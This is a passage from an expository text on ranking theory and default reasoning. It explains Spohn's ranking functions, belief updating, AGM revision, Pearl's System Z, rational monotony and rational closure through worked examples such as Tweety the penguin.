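So "Tweety is a penguin" has rank 1, "Tweety flies" has rank 0 and "Tweety does not fly" has rank 1. By convention, a contradiction has infinite rank.

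Ranks measure disbelief, so rank 0 means "not disbelieved" rather than "believed". Since some world has rank 0, at least one of A and "not A" must have rank 0. If both do, the person has no opinion about A. A person believes A when they disbelieve "not A", which means that κ(not A) is above zero.

The *firmness* of A is κ(not A) − κ(A). It is positive if the person believes A, negative if the person disbelieves A, and zero if the person has no opinion. In the example, "Tweety flies" has firmness 1 and "Tweety is a penguin" has firmness −1. If the person believes A, the firmness of A is the rank of not A.

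Someone who believes A and B separately also believes "A and B". The rank of its negation, "not A or not B", is the smaller of the ranks of "not A" and "not B", and both are positive because A and B are believed. High probability does not carry over to conjunctions in this way, which is the source of the lottery paradox.

The *conditional rank* of B given A measures how much more surprising it would be to find B true once we know A:

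κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

Given that Tweety is a penguin, flying has rank 4 − 1 = 3 and not flying has rank 1 − 1 = 0. So, on this condition, we believe with firmness 3 that Tweety does not fly.

A ranking satisfies the rule "if A, normally B" when κ(not B | A) is above zero, that is, when the least surprising world that verifies the rule has a lower rank than any world that falsifies it. The ranking above satisfies both "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly".

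Many other rankings satisfy these rules. If we accept only the conclusions that hold in every ranking that satisfies a set of rules, we get Adams's p-entailment again, which leaves open whether red birds fly. A single ranking determines whether the person believes that they fly, believes that they don't, or has no opinion, and it does the same for every such question, but somebody has to choose the ranking. Spohn's theory takes the ranking as given, whereas Pearl's System Z computes one from the rules.

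### The dictionary between ranks and probabilities

Ranks obey nearly the same laws as probabilities, with the minimum in place of the sum and addition in place of multiplication. Low ranks correspond to high probabilities.

| Probability | Rank |
|---|---|
| P(A) is the sum of the probabilities of the A-worlds | κ(A) is the minimum of the ranks of the A-worlds |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | min(κ(A), κ(not A)) = 0 |
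| P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) | κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A) |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A) |
| A and B are independent: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | A and B are independent: κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B), and likewise for their negations |

Spohn explains the resemblance with an idea he credits mainly to Kurt Weichselberger. Let ε be a very small positive number, and give each world w the probability c × ε^κ(w), where c is a positive constant that may differ from world to world. At least one world must have exponent 0, or the probabilities could not add up to one. If the two penguin worlds have the constants c₁ and c₂, then

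P(penguin) = c₁ε + c₂ε⁴ = ε × (c₁ + c₂ε³).

As ε shrinks, the bracket approaches c₁, so the probability shrinks like ε to the power 1. The exponent of the sum is the smaller of the exponents 1 and 4, which is why ranks take the minimum. For the conditional probability we divide:

P(flies | penguin) = c₂ε⁴ / (c₁ε + c₂ε⁴) = ε³ × c₂ / (c₁ + c₂ε³).

This shrinks like ε³, because dividing probabilities subtracts their exponents (4 − 1 = 3). Multiplying probabilities adds the exponents. If ε is 0.01 and the constants are roughly equal, Tweety has about a one in a hundred chance of being a penguin, and a penguin has about a one in a million chance of flying.

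Goldszmidt and Pearl suggest everyday words for the exponents. When A has rank 1, we believe A is false; at rank 2 we believe this strongly, and at rank 3 very strongly.

Translating probabilities into ranks drops the constants, so ranks cannot capture how many small chances add up. A thousand worlds of rank 1 together have rank 1. Spohn compares probability to a fight over territory, in which each proposition is a team with the combined weight of its members, and ranking to a race, in which a team does only as well as its best runner. Goldszmidt and Pearl consider the loss reasonable in exchange for beliefs that stay closed under conjunction, at least in everyday reasoning, where chains of argument are short. Ranks would not suit an insurer, whose business consists of adding up small chances.

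### Potential surprise and possibility

The economist G. L. S. Shackle used the minimum rule before Spohn, in measuring "potential surprise" on a scale from 0 to 1. In his system too, the surprise of "A or B" is the smaller of the surprises of A and B, and at least one of A and "not A" has surprise 0. Spohn calls the similarity "amazing", but points out that Shackle treats conjunctions differently. Shackle takes the surprise of "A and B" to be the larger of the surprise of A and the surprise of B given A, while Spohn adds the two.

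Shackle's rule keeps only the larger of two degrees of surprise, so the smaller one can be lost. Suppose that being a penguin has rank 3 and that flying, given being a penguin, has rank 1. Under Shackle's rule, a flying penguin and a flightless one both have surprise 3, so the degrees for whole worlds no longer show that penguins normally do not fly. Spohn's rule adds the ranks, which gives the flying penguin rank 4 and the flightless one rank 3. Subtracting 3 from 4 then recovers the rank of flying given being a penguin. Spohn concludes that Shackle had no workable account of conditional surprise, and therefore none of how surprise should change. Shackle had considered something like the sum but thought the maximum simpler and less unrealistic.

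Shackle also allowed propositions other than contradictions to have the maximum degree of surprise. Spohn's 1988 definition rules this out, because under his rules for revising beliefs a person could never stop disbelieving such a proposition.

Possibility theory, developed by Lotfi Zadeh, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, gives each proposition a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and "A or B" the larger of the degrees of A and B. Shenoy (1991), in *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, reports that a rank is the negative logarithm of a degree of possibility. With logarithms to base 2, ranks 0, 1 and 2 correspond to possibilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The static parts of the two theories therefore match, but the theories differ in conditional degrees, which ranking theory defines by subtraction. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, says that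 Dubois and Prade had difficulty motivating conditional degrees of possibility.

### Updating with a stated firmness

Spohn's update takes a proposition A and a number α, the firmness with which the person is to believe A afterwards. The new rank κ′ of a world w is

- κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true in w;
- κ(w) − κ(not A) + α, if A is false in w.

The ranks of the A-worlds shift so that the lowest is 0, and the ranks of the other worlds shift so that the lowest is α. Differences in rank within each group stay the same, since information about A alone gives no reason to change them.

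If we accept with firmness 2 that Tweety is a penguin, the flightless penguin drops from 1 to 0 and the flying penguin from 4 to 3. The ordinary flying bird rises from 0 to 2 and the other flightless bird from 2 to 4. If Tweety then takes off, the least surprising flying world is the ordinary bird, at 2, so we give up the penguin report. If we had accepted the report with firmness 4, the ordinary bird would be at 4 and the flying penguin still at 3, so we would conclude that Tweety is a flying penguin. With firmness 3 the two worlds tie, and we have no opinion on whether Tweety is a penguin. Our conclusion now depends on the informant's reliability, which we could not represent with the strong and weak rules.

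The same operation can also weaken a belief. If the person already believes A with firmness β, an α above β strengthens the belief, an α below β weakens it, and an α of 0 leaves the person with no opinion about A.

A second update can undo the first. Before the report, we believed with firmness 1 that Tweety was not a penguin. If we update the new ranking on "not a penguin" with firmness 1, the original ranks return: the non-penguins go from 2 and 4 to 0 and 2, and the penguins from 0 and 3 to 1 and 4. This works in general because an update changes only the distance between the A-worlds and the others, which a second update can restore.

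Spohn also proves that two updates give the same result in either order if "A and B", "A and not B" and "not A and B" all start at rank 0. The late train and the rain meet this condition. If we accept the late train with firmness α and the rain with firmness β, the ranks in either order are 0 for both, β for the late train only, α for the rain only, and α + β for neither (plus any rank that "neither" had at the start). If we then learn that one of the reports was false, we give up the one we accepted less firmly. (If the degrees can be infinite ordinals, α + β must also equal β + α, which is not always true.) In Shenoy's example, a detective with three suspects hears a weak alibi from one and a stronger alibi from another. The detective disbelieves in the guilt of the suspect with the weak alibi to degree 1 and of the one with the stronger alibi to degree 2, whichever of them speaks first.

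The order of updates can matter when the condition fails. Shenoy describes waking to a radio announcement that it is snowing, then opening the curtains and seeing only old snow blowing about. Reversing the two updates would reverse the final belief, but this is not a problem, because the look through the window was meant to replace the announcement.

Evidence can also bear on several alternatives at once. In *Ranking Functions*, Huber describes a hotel guest who knows that the carpet in the room is beige, brown or black but has no opinion about which. In poor light the carpet looks dark, so beige rises to rank 1 while brown and black stay at 0. The guest already gave dark furniture rank 0 if the carpet is beige and rank 3 if it is brown or black. Adding each of these ranks to the new rank of the corresponding colour and taking the lowest total gives the new rank of dark furniture: min(0 +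 1, 3 + 0, 3 + 0) = 1. The guest, who had no opinion about the furniture, now weakly believes that it is not dark. This method of updating ranks is the counterpart of a rule for probabilities that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced in 1965 for evidence that makes nothing certain.

Keeping the distances within each group fixed has a drawback. If the guest considers two matters independent before an update on one of them, they stay independent afterwards. Suppose the guest thinks, before looking, that the carpet's colour has nothing to do with whether the lamp distorts colours. After the guest sees the carpet and updates on its colour, the two are still independent, so learning that the lamp does distort colours cannot weaken the belief that the carpet is dark, though it clearly should. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision II*, reports that Jonathan Weisberg raised this objection against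 both ranking theory and the corresponding theory of probability. One could reply that the guest should include how the carpet looks among the propositions and update on that, but then somebody has to specify in advance how every appearance depends on every condition that might distort it.

### "All things considered" and "nothing else considered"

A report that supports A with strength 2 can specify either how firmly the person should end up believing A or how much that firmness should change. Goldszmidt and Pearl call the first kind of report "all things considered" and the second "nothing else considered". Spohn's update is for "all things considered" reports.

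Their example is a party to which Mary and Bill are invited. If Mary goes, Bill normally stays home. Let the world in which both come have rank 3 and the other three worlds rank 0. We then have no opinion on whether Mary will come or whether Bill will, but we believe with firmness 3 that they will not both come.

We see Mary very well dressed, and this makes us believe with firmness 2 that she will come. The two worlds where she does not come rise to rank 2. Bill's coming now has rank min(3, 2) = 2, so we also believe with firmness 2 that Bill will stay home.

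Then someone tells us of a hunch, of strength 2, that Bill will come. Before this, his coming had rank 2 and his staying home had rank 0. If the informant knows everything we know and has taken it into account, we should end up believing with firmness 2 that Bill will come. The worlds with Bill move down by 2, so that the best of them has rank 0, and the worlds without him move up by 2. If the informant knows nothing about Mary's dress or how Mary affects Bill, the hunch should only shift the balance by 2 in Bill's favour, so that his coming and his staying home both have rank 0.

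| Who comes | At the start | After seeing Mary | Hunch, all things considered | Hunch, nothing else considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| only Mary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| only Bill | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

All things considered, we believe that Bill will come (firmness 2) and that Mary will not (firmness 1). With nothing else considered, we are back to having no opinion about either guest, but we now believe that exactly one of them will come, since "both" has rank 1 and "neither" has rank 2.

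Shenoy's formulation makes the "nothing else considered" update simple. It represents the evidence as a ranking, with 0 for the worlds in which Bill comes and 2 for the others. The update adds this ranking to the current ranks, giving 3, 2, 2 and 4, and subtracts the lowest total, leaving 1, 0, 0 and 2. In terms of probability, the strength 2 means the evidence is on the order of ε² times as probable if Bill stays home as it is if he comes.

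This update works by addition, so it gives the same result in any order. If we had heard the hunch before seeing Mary, the final ranks would still be 1, 0, 0 and 2. Two "all things considered" reports can conflict, and then the later one prevails. If we first set the firmness of Bill's coming to 2 and then that of Mary's coming to 2, the final ranks are 1, 0, 2 and 4, so we expect Mary but not Bill. Spohn's theorem about order does not apply here, because the world in which both come starts at 3.

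Adding up evidence is right only if the pieces are independent. When two informants pass on the same rumour, adding their reports counts it twice. So the choice between the two updates depends on what the informants knew and where they got it, and the ranks do not contain that information.

### Repeated revision

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes a person by a set of beliefs and, as *Ranking Theory* explains, an *entrenchment ordering*, which records how reluctant the person is to give up each belief. When new information contradicts the old beliefs, the person gives up the least entrenched ones first. For a single change of belief, AGM agrees with ranking theory.

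AGM and ranking theory differ when beliefs change a second time. An AGM revision produces a new set of beliefs but not the new entrenchment ordering that the next revision needs. Spohn found the same gap in bare orderings of worlds. He objects in *Ranks AGM Style* that "belief revision theory does not deserve its name" until someone fills this gap.

Goldszmidt and Pearl also object to treating revision as a function of beliefs alone. Two people may both believe that Tweety is an ordinary flying bird, but one regards a penguin as the least surprising exception and the other a bird with a broken wing. If the old beliefs and the news together determine the new beliefs, both people must draw the same conclusion on hearing that Tweety cannot fly, despite this difference.

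Adnan Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further postulates for repeated revision in 1997. One of them requires that if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the person ends up with the same beliefs as if only the second had arrived. Ranking functions satisfy all four, as Huber notes. But the postulates only restrict the next ordering, whereas a ranking and a stated firmness determine it completely.

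In Huber's example, Sophia trusts weather forecasts and expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days, so she expects rain on Wednesday too. Tuesday turns out sunny. With the ranks Huber gives her, Sophia concludes that forecasts are not always reliable and again expects sun on Wednesday. She can recover that expectation because the first update changed the worlds' ranks without erasing the differences between them.

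### Where the numbers come from

It is fairly clear what it means to give up one belief more readily than another, but much less clear what it means for a belief to have firmness 3 rather than 4. Spohn admits in the 2007 paper that ranks "look arbitrary and seem to lack intuitive access". Spohn's update depends on the gaps between ranks, which would be meaningless if only the order of the ranks mattered.

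In *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, Matthias Hild and Spohn (2008) derive ranks from how a person gives up beliefs. To *contract* by A is to stop believing A without coming to believe its negation. In ranking theory this is an update on A with firmness 0, or no change if the person did not believe A. Contraction doesn't require us to specify a firmness, so we can ask someone to give up several beliefs in a row and observe which others they keep, without assuming any ranks.

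One contraction is enough to compare the ranks of A and B. In it, a person gives up the belief that neither A nor B is true. If the person then stops disbelieving A, A's rank is no higher than B's.

Comparing gaps between ranks takes several contractions. Suppose a crime has a single culprit, and a detective disbelieves that it was Ann, Ben, Carl or Dora, with ranks 2, 5, 1 and 7 respectively. The detective first gives up the belief that the culprit is neither Ann nor Ben, which lowers Ann's and Ben's ranks by 2, to 0 and 3. The detective then gives up the belief that it is neither Carl nor Dora, which lowers Carl's and Dora's ranks by 1, to 0 and 6. Ben's rank now equals the gap between Ann and Ben, and Dora's equals the gap between Carl and Dora. A third contraction, by "neither Ben nor Dora", shows that Ben's rank is lower, so the gap between Ann and Ben is smaller. Such comparisons determine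 all the ranks up to the choice of a unit, just as comparing lengths determines them up to the choice between metres and feet.

The proof also yields a complete list of laws for repeated contraction, a subject that, according to Kern-Isberner, Bock and colleagues, few papers have addressed. Under one law, if two disbelieved propositions exclude each other, the order in which the person stops disbelieving them makes no difference. Spohn finds the laws convincing but concedes that "our intuitions are already shaped by ranking theory".

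A more serious worry is that the method needs a very large stock of propositions. Every rank that occurs must belong to at least six mutually exclusive propositions, and the person's other ranks must reproduce every gap. The four Tweety worlds fall far short of this requirement. If we change the flying penguin's rank from 4 to 5, every sequence of contractions still has the same results. Contractions can only compare that rank with the ranks of the other two exceptions, 1 and 2, and with their sum, and both 4 and 5 exceed the sum. Yet the change affects Spohn's update, since a penguin report accepted with firmness 4 would now leave us with no opinion when Tweety takes off. In small examples, then, the numbers carry more information than the person's contractions can justify. Each person's unit is also arbitrary, so firmness 3 for one person need not match firmness 3 for another.

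Huber (2006), in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*, measures the degree of disbelief in a proposition by the number of independent and only minimally reliable informants who must affirm it before the disbelief ends. In one example, Huber disbelieves that Madrid is the capital of Spain and stands on a busy square in Madrid while passers-by say that it is. If the disbelief ends after exactly n of them have spoken, its degree is n.

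This measure supports an argument for the minimum rule. Suppose the degree of "A or B" were lower than those of both A and B. After enough people have said "A or B", the listener no longer disbelieves it but still disbelieves each of A and B, and so believes "not A" and "not B" without believing "neither". Now suppose the degree of "A or B" were higher than that of A. Everyone who says A also supports "A or B", so after enough people have said A, the listener no longer disbelieves A but still disbelieves "A or B", which is incoherent because A implies "A or B". To avoid both problems, the degree of "A or B" must equal the lower of the two. Huber proves that a person's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, and stay so as information comes in, exactly when the degrees of disbelief obey the ranking axioms and the person updates by the corresponding rules.

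Huber concedes that real informants are neither independent nor minimally reliable, so the count describes what would happen with ideal informants. The method also depends on each informant moving the listener by the same amount, however many have already spoken. This assumption is the same as the additive rule for independent evidence, so someone who doubts that firmness adds up will not accept the count as a measurement of it.

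The argument also assumes that beliefs ought to be closed under conjunction, which those who identify belief with high probability deny. In *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, Raidl and Spohn try a different defence, judging degrees of belief by how well they track the truth. Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy had proposed a measure that penalizes having more confidence in a falsehood than in a truth, and it favours probabilities and rules out ranking functions. Raidl and Spohn's measure also rewards having more confidence in a truth than in a falsehood, and it favours ranking functions. Accuracy therefore does not settle the matter without an independent reason to prefer one of the two measures.

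## Pearl's System Z: ordering rules by what they tolerate

Spohn's theory needs somebody to supply the ranks, but Judea Pearl's System Z computes them from the rules alone.

### Labelling the rules and ranking the worlds

System Z runs the consistency test for rules and keeps a record of when each rule leaves. Goldszmidt and Pearl set it out as follows:

1. Find every rule that the whole set tolerates, meaning that some world verifies it and falsifies no rule in the set. Label these rules 0 and remove them.
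2. Find every remaining rule that the remaining set tolerates. Label these rules 1 and remove them.
3. Continue with labels 2, 3 and so on until no rules remain. Inconsistent rules fail the test and have no ranking.

The labels determine the rank of each world w:

κ(w) = 0, if w falsifies no rule;
κ(w) = 1 + the highest label of any rule that w falsifies, otherwise.

As in Spohn's theory, the rank κ of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. The rules *z-entail* "if A, normally B" when κ(A and B) is lower than κ(A and not B).

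System Z removes the five bird rules in two rounds. It first removes "birds fly", "birds have wings" and "flying things are airborne", and labels them 0. It can remove the two penguin rules only after "birds fly" is gone, so it labels them 1.

Of the 32 worlds, seven have rank 0, thirteen have rank 1 and twelve have rank 2. Sixteen of the 32 contain a penguin. Whether the penguin is airborne never changes the rank of these worlds, so the table omits it.

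| The penguin is | Highest-labelled rules it falsifies | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| a flightless bird with wings | "birds fly" (0) | 1 |
| a flightless bird without wings | "birds fly" and "birds have wings" (0) | 1 |
| a flying bird | "penguins do not fly" (1) | 2 |
| flightless and not a bird | "penguins are birds" (1) | 2 |
| flying and not a bird | both penguin rules (1) | 2 |

The Tweety example used to illustrate Spohn's theory gave a flightless penguin rank 1 and any other flightless bird rank 2, so someone who learned that Tweety could not fly would suspect that Tweety was a penguin. System Z gives both rank 1 and leaves open whether Tweety is a penguin, since the rules give no reason to prefer either answer.

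### The four questions about birds

A penguin that is a bird has rank 1 if it does not fly and rank 2 if it does, so penguins that are birds do not fly. This conclusion already follows by p-entailment.

Adding the proposition "it is red" lets us ask about red birds. It doubles the number of worlds but changes no rank, since no rule involves colour. The lowest-ranked worlds where a red bird flies have rank 0, and the lowest-ranked worlds where one does not fly have rank 1, so it follows that red birds fly. The same reasoning shows that birds are airborne, a chained conclusion that p-entailment leaves undecided.

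Penguins with wings and penguins without wings both have rank 1, so System Z can't determine whether penguins normally have wings. The same is true of beaks and egg-laying. This is the *drowning problem*, in which a class that is exceptional in one respect fails to inherit the other normal properties of the wider class. Goldszmidt and Pearl call this the main weakness of the system.

We can see how this happens from a shortcut for answering questions. We read the rules as material implications and find the lowest number i for which A is consistent with all the rules labelled i or higher. That number is the rank of A, and what normally follows from A is whatever A and those rules imply in classical logic. For red birds we can keep all five rules, but for penguins we must drop the rules labelled 0, which leaves only the two penguin rules. Only "birds fly" causes the conflict, but "birds have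 wings" is dropped too because it has the same label.

For the last question, we add the rule "Cs fly", where C is a class unrelated to penguins. The set tolerates this rule, so its label is 0. A flying penguin that is a C falsifies "penguins do not fly" and has rank 2. A penguin that is a C and a bird but does not fly falsifies "birds fly" and "Cs fly" and has rank 1, so it follows that a penguin that is a C does not fly. Hector Geffner, who later developed a rival system with Pearl, drew attention to this result.

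This conclusion is hard to defend. "Penguins do not fly" has label 1 only because it conflicts with "birds fly", which has nothing to do with the Cs. If we delete "birds fly", all the remaining rules get label 0, and System Z no longer decides whether a penguin that is a C flies. The rules about Quakers and Republicans also both have label 0, so System Z sensibly draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. The penguin case has the same form, but "birds fly", a rule about a third class, decides it. Deleting that rule also lets System Z conclude that penguins have wings, since a winged, flightless penguin then falsifies no rule.

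Boutilier's *What is a Default Priority?* shows that label-1 rules do not always have priority over label-0 rules. Suppose we add the rule that zoo animals are normally not flying penguins. Its label is 0, since a flying zoo bird of another kind verifies it and falsifies nothing. But only a flying penguin can falsify it, and a flying penguin also falsifies "penguins do not fly". So we can never give up the zoo rule while keeping the penguin rule, although the zoo rule has the lower label. Boutilier proposes measuring a rule's priority by the rank of the least surprising world that falsifies it, which is 2 for both rules.

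### Every admissible ranking, or only the lowest

An *admissible* ranking satisfies all the rules in a set, and a conclusion is p-entailed only if it holds in every admissible ranking. One such ranking puts all flying red birds at rank 5 and the lowest-ranked flightless red bird at rank 1. It satisfies "birds fly" because the lowest-ranked flying bird of another colour has rank 0. Red birds do not fly in this ranking, so "red birds fly" is not p-entailed.

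Z-entailment uses only the admissible ranking that gives every world its lowest possible rank. The existence of this ranking needs proof, because lowering one world's rank might require raising another's. If each world is given the smaller of its ranks in two admissible rankings, the resulting ranking is also admissible. When a world falsifies a rule and its smaller rank comes from ranking R, R gives some world that verifies the rule an even lower rank, and taking the smaller of two ranks cannot raise that rank. Combining all admissible rankings in this way gives an admissible ranking that is at least as low as any other at every world.

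The labels give exactly this ranking. In any admissible ranking, the least surprising penguin must be a flightless bird, because a penguin that falsifies either penguin rule is more surprising than some penguin that verifies it. This flightless bird falsifies "birds fly", so some flying bird must be less surprising, and the penguin's rank is at least 1. A penguin that flies or is not a bird must be more surprising still, so its rank is at least 2. These lower bounds are the ranks in the table, and repeating the argument layer by layer proves the general case.

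### Rational monotony

Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, came to the same ranking by way of principles of inference. They consider System P too weak, since it leaves open whether red birds fly, and add a principle called *rational monotony*:

If A normally gives C, and A does not normally give "not B", then A and B together normally give C.

Rational monotony requires only that we not expect B to be false given A, whereas cautious monotony, its counterpart in System P, requires that we expect B to be true. For example, if birds normally fly and we have no reason to expect that a bird is not red, then red birds normally fly. Lehmann and Magidor find the rule attractive because people need not retract a conclusion when they learn a fact whose negation they had no grounds to infer.

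Unlike the principles of System P, this one has a premise that a certain conclusion does not follow. P-entailment violates it, because the five rules p-entail neither "red birds fly" nor "birds are normally not red".

Every ranking function satisfies rational monotony. If A does not normally give "not B", then B is true in at least one of the lowest-ranked A-worlds. The lowest-ranked worlds where A and B are both true are therefore among the lowest-ranked A-worlds, and C is true in all of those. Lehmann and Magidor call a set of conclusions *rational* if it obeys System P and rational monotony, and they prove that, conversely, every rational set comes from arranging worlds in levels. (With infinitely many propositions, whole numbers may not be enough to number the levels.) Accepting rational monotony therefore means accepting that any two worlds can be compared in normality.

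High probability in the ordinary sense does not guarantee it. On the island with 200 birds, 190 of which fly, let a rule count as true if its conditional probability is at least 0.95. Suppose twelve of the birds are red, including the eight flightless birds that are not penguins. Then "birds fly" is true, at 0.95, and "birds are normally not red" is false, at 0.94. But "red birds fly" is also false, because two thirds of the red birds do not fly.

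The principle does hold for *nonstandard* probabilities, which can be infinitesimal, that is, greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Let "if A, normally B" be true when P(not B | A) is infinitesimal or P(A) is zero. When the probabilities are above zero,

P(not C | A and B) ≤ P(not C | A) / P(B | A).

If A normally gives C, the numerator is infinitesimal. If A does not normally give "not B", the denominator is not infinitesimal. When both conditions hold, the ratio is infinitesimal, so A and B together normally give C. The bound for cautious monotony came from the same inequality, with a denominator close to one.

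Lehmann and Magidor prove that such a distribution exists for every rational set of conclusions, provided the basic propositions can be listed one after another. With finitely many worlds, one such distribution gives all worlds of the same rank the same probability and makes each rank as a whole ε times as probable as the one below it, where ε is infinitesimal. Under the bird rules, a penguin then has wings with probability about 1/2, because it has wings in two of the four penguin worlds of rank 1.

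Lehmann and Magidor regard this result as strong support for rational monotony. It supports the principle for anyone whose beliefs fit a single distribution of this kind. In Adams's logic, however, a conclusion follows only if it holds in all suitable distributions, and the set of such conclusions need not be rational, even though each distribution gives a rational set.

### Rational closure

Rational monotony does not by itself determine what follows from the bird rules. Many rational sets of conclusions contain those rules, including some in which red birds do not fly. Keeping only the conclusions common to all these sets does not help, because the result, as Lehmann and Magidor prove, is the same as System P's. They therefore look for the best rational set, and explain "best" through an argument between two people who accept the same rules but defend different sets of conclusions.

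Suppose Ann adopts the conclusions of System Z. Ben raises all wingless, flightless penguins that are birds from rank 1 to rank 2, and so concludes that penguins have wings. Ann objects that this conclusion has no support. Ben can defend it only by finding a conclusion that Ann draws and he does not, about a situation she considers more usual than meeting a penguin, but there is none. He can object that Ann concludes that wingless penguins are birds, which he does not. But Ann can answer that Ben's extra conclusion is about penguins in general, which Ben himself considers less unusual than wingless penguins. Her set of conclusions is therefore preferable.

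The *rational closure* of a set of rules is the rational set of conclusions that is preferable in this sense to every other rational set containing the rules. Some infinite sets of rules have no rational closure, but every finite set has one, and it can be computed. A proposition is *exceptional* for a set of rules if the rules, read as material implications, imply that it is false. The computation starts with all the rules, and each round keeps only those whose if-part is exceptional for the rules that remain. The rank of A is the number of rounds until A is no longer exceptional. "If A, normally B" belongs to the rational closure when "A and not B" has a higher rank than A.

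Goldszmidt and Pearl showed that rational closure and z-entailment give the same conclusions, because both procedures remove the same rules in each round. If the if-part of a rule is not exceptional, it is true in some world that falsifies none of the rules. That world therefore verifies the rule, so the set of rules tolerates it.

Lehmann and Magidor's version also covers rules without exceptions. They would write the strict form of "penguins are birds" as the rule "if something is a penguin and not a bird, then normally a contradiction holds." A penguin that is not a bird then stays exceptional in every round, so it never receives a rank.

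### The three composers

The best-known objection to rational monotony comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Strasser and Antonelli (2019), in *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, present it as follows. We believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Then we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. Either Verdi is French or Bizet is Italian, and we cannot tell which. We still believe that Satie is French, because we have no reason to change our mind about him. But we no longer deny that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, because Verdi might be French.

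According to rational monotony, we should then keep believing that Satie is French if we also learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. But that would mean all three composers have the same nationality, and Strasser and Antonelli hold that we would suspend judgement about Satie.

A defender of ranking functions can question that last step. These are the possibilities once we know that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots:

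| Verdi | Bizet | Satie | Original beliefs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | French | Verdi |
| Italian | Italian | French | Bizet |
| French | French | Italian | Verdi and Satie |
| Italian | Italian | Italian | Bizet and Satie |

If we hold the three beliefs equally firmly and independently of each other, each mistake adds the same amount to the rank. When we learn that all three composers share a nationality, "all French" requires one mistake and "all Italian" requires two, so it seems quite reasonable to keep believing that Satie is French. If we had been surer of Verdi than of Bizet, we would have concluded from the first piece of news that Bizet is Italian. We would still have denied that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, so rational monotony would not apply. If we had been surer of Bizet, we would again conclude that all three are French.

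This reply assumes that we can always compare the firmness of two beliefs. Someone might find the belief about Verdi neither firmer than the belief about Bizet, nor less firm, nor equally firm. For such a person, one possibility is worse than another only if it involves all the same mistakes and more. "All Italian" is then worse than "only Satie French", but neither is comparable with "all French", and Stalnaker's three judgements follow. Lehmann and Magidor use an example of David Makinson's with the same structure, three states of which only two are comparable, to show that System P does not guarantee rational monotony. The disagreement is therefore about whether rational people may leave some beliefs uncompared. Lehmann and Magidor's theorem about infinitesimals means that people who do so cannot be reasoning from a single probability distribution, and many people's opinions about composers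 are surely not definite enough to fix one.

Another possible reply is that the example concerns the wrong kind of inference. Stalnaker (1994) notes that a nonmonotonic consequence may be either part of what a statement implicitly conveys or something to accept after revising one's beliefs. The composers example illustrates revision, so one could keep rational monotony for rules about how things normally go. This reply is awkward for Lehmann and Magidor, who explain "if A, normally B" as a readiness to jump to the conclusion B when A is one's information about the world, and for Goldszmidt and Pearl, who use the same rankings for rules and for revising beliefs.

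System Z avoids the paradox in an unattractive way. Suppose we write the three beliefs as rules, all with label 0: normally Verdi is Italian, normally Bizet is French, and normally Satie is French. Every world in which Verdi and Bizet are compatriots falsifies at least one of these rules, so it has rank 1 whether or not Satie is French. Once we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, it therefore no longer follows that Satie is French. The belief about Satie drowns, as the belief about the penguin's wings does, so rational monotony can't be applied to it.

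### As normal as the rules permit

All the conclusions that System Z adds to p-entailment depend on the assumption that every situation is as normal as the rules permit. Goldszmidt and Pearl call this "reasonable cautiousness", because we treat each situation as a serious possibility unless the rules force us not to. But treating one possibility as unsurprising makes its alternatives surprising by comparison. Flightless animals that are not birds falsify no rule, so they have rank 0, while flightless birds have rank 1. System Z therefore implies that whatever does not fly is normally not a bird. That conclusion is wrong in the aviary with one tortoise and a thousand birds, ten of which are flightless.

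Lehmann and Magidor give a similar example. If we add "rich people are normally Republicans" to the rules about Quakers and Republicans, it follows that Quakers are normally not rich. None of the rules is about the wealth of Quakers, and the conclusion follows only because a rich Quaker must be an exception to at least one rule. Lehmann and Magidor consider the conclusion debatable.

Where a situation already involves an exception, the same assumption makes System Z draw too few conclusions. Boutilier traces the drowning problem to it. The rules only require a wingless penguin to be less normal than an ordinary bird, so making it as normal as they permit gives it the same rank as a winged penguin. Boutilier's other example doesn't involve classes and subclasses. Its rules are that if it is raining, I normally walk to school, and if it is Friday, I normally have a meeting. On a rainy Friday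 when I did not walk, it no longer follows that I have a meeting, because both rules have label 0 and a world that breaks both has the same rank as a world that breaks one. Later systems repair this by adding up penalties for broken rules or by comparing which rules are broken.

Lehmann and Magidor defend the cautious answer with a case they discussed with Pearl. Most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. System Z does not infer whether Jon is blond. If we later learn that most short Swedes are blond, we can add that as a rule. But if the system had inferred that Jon is blond, and we then learned that only half of short Swedes are, we could not cancel the inference by adding "short Swedes are normally not blond", because that would be false too.

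We can correct the conclusion that red birds fly if it is wrong, so the same argument doesn't count against it. If birds normally fly but only half of the red ones do, red birds must be rare among birds, and we can add the true rule "birds are normally not red". Flying and flightless red birds then both have rank 1, and System Z no longer concludes that red birds fly. We can't correct the conclusion about Jon this way, because short Swedes already count as exceptional.

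The argument is good as long as users can only assert rules. If they could also deny rules, they could correct the bolder system too, for example by stating that short Swedes are *not* normally blond, without implying that they normally have some other colour of hair. The timid system also creates a lot of work, because someone has to write down separately that penguins have wings, have beaks and lay eggs. Lehmann and Magidor admit that useful sets of rules would probably be very large.

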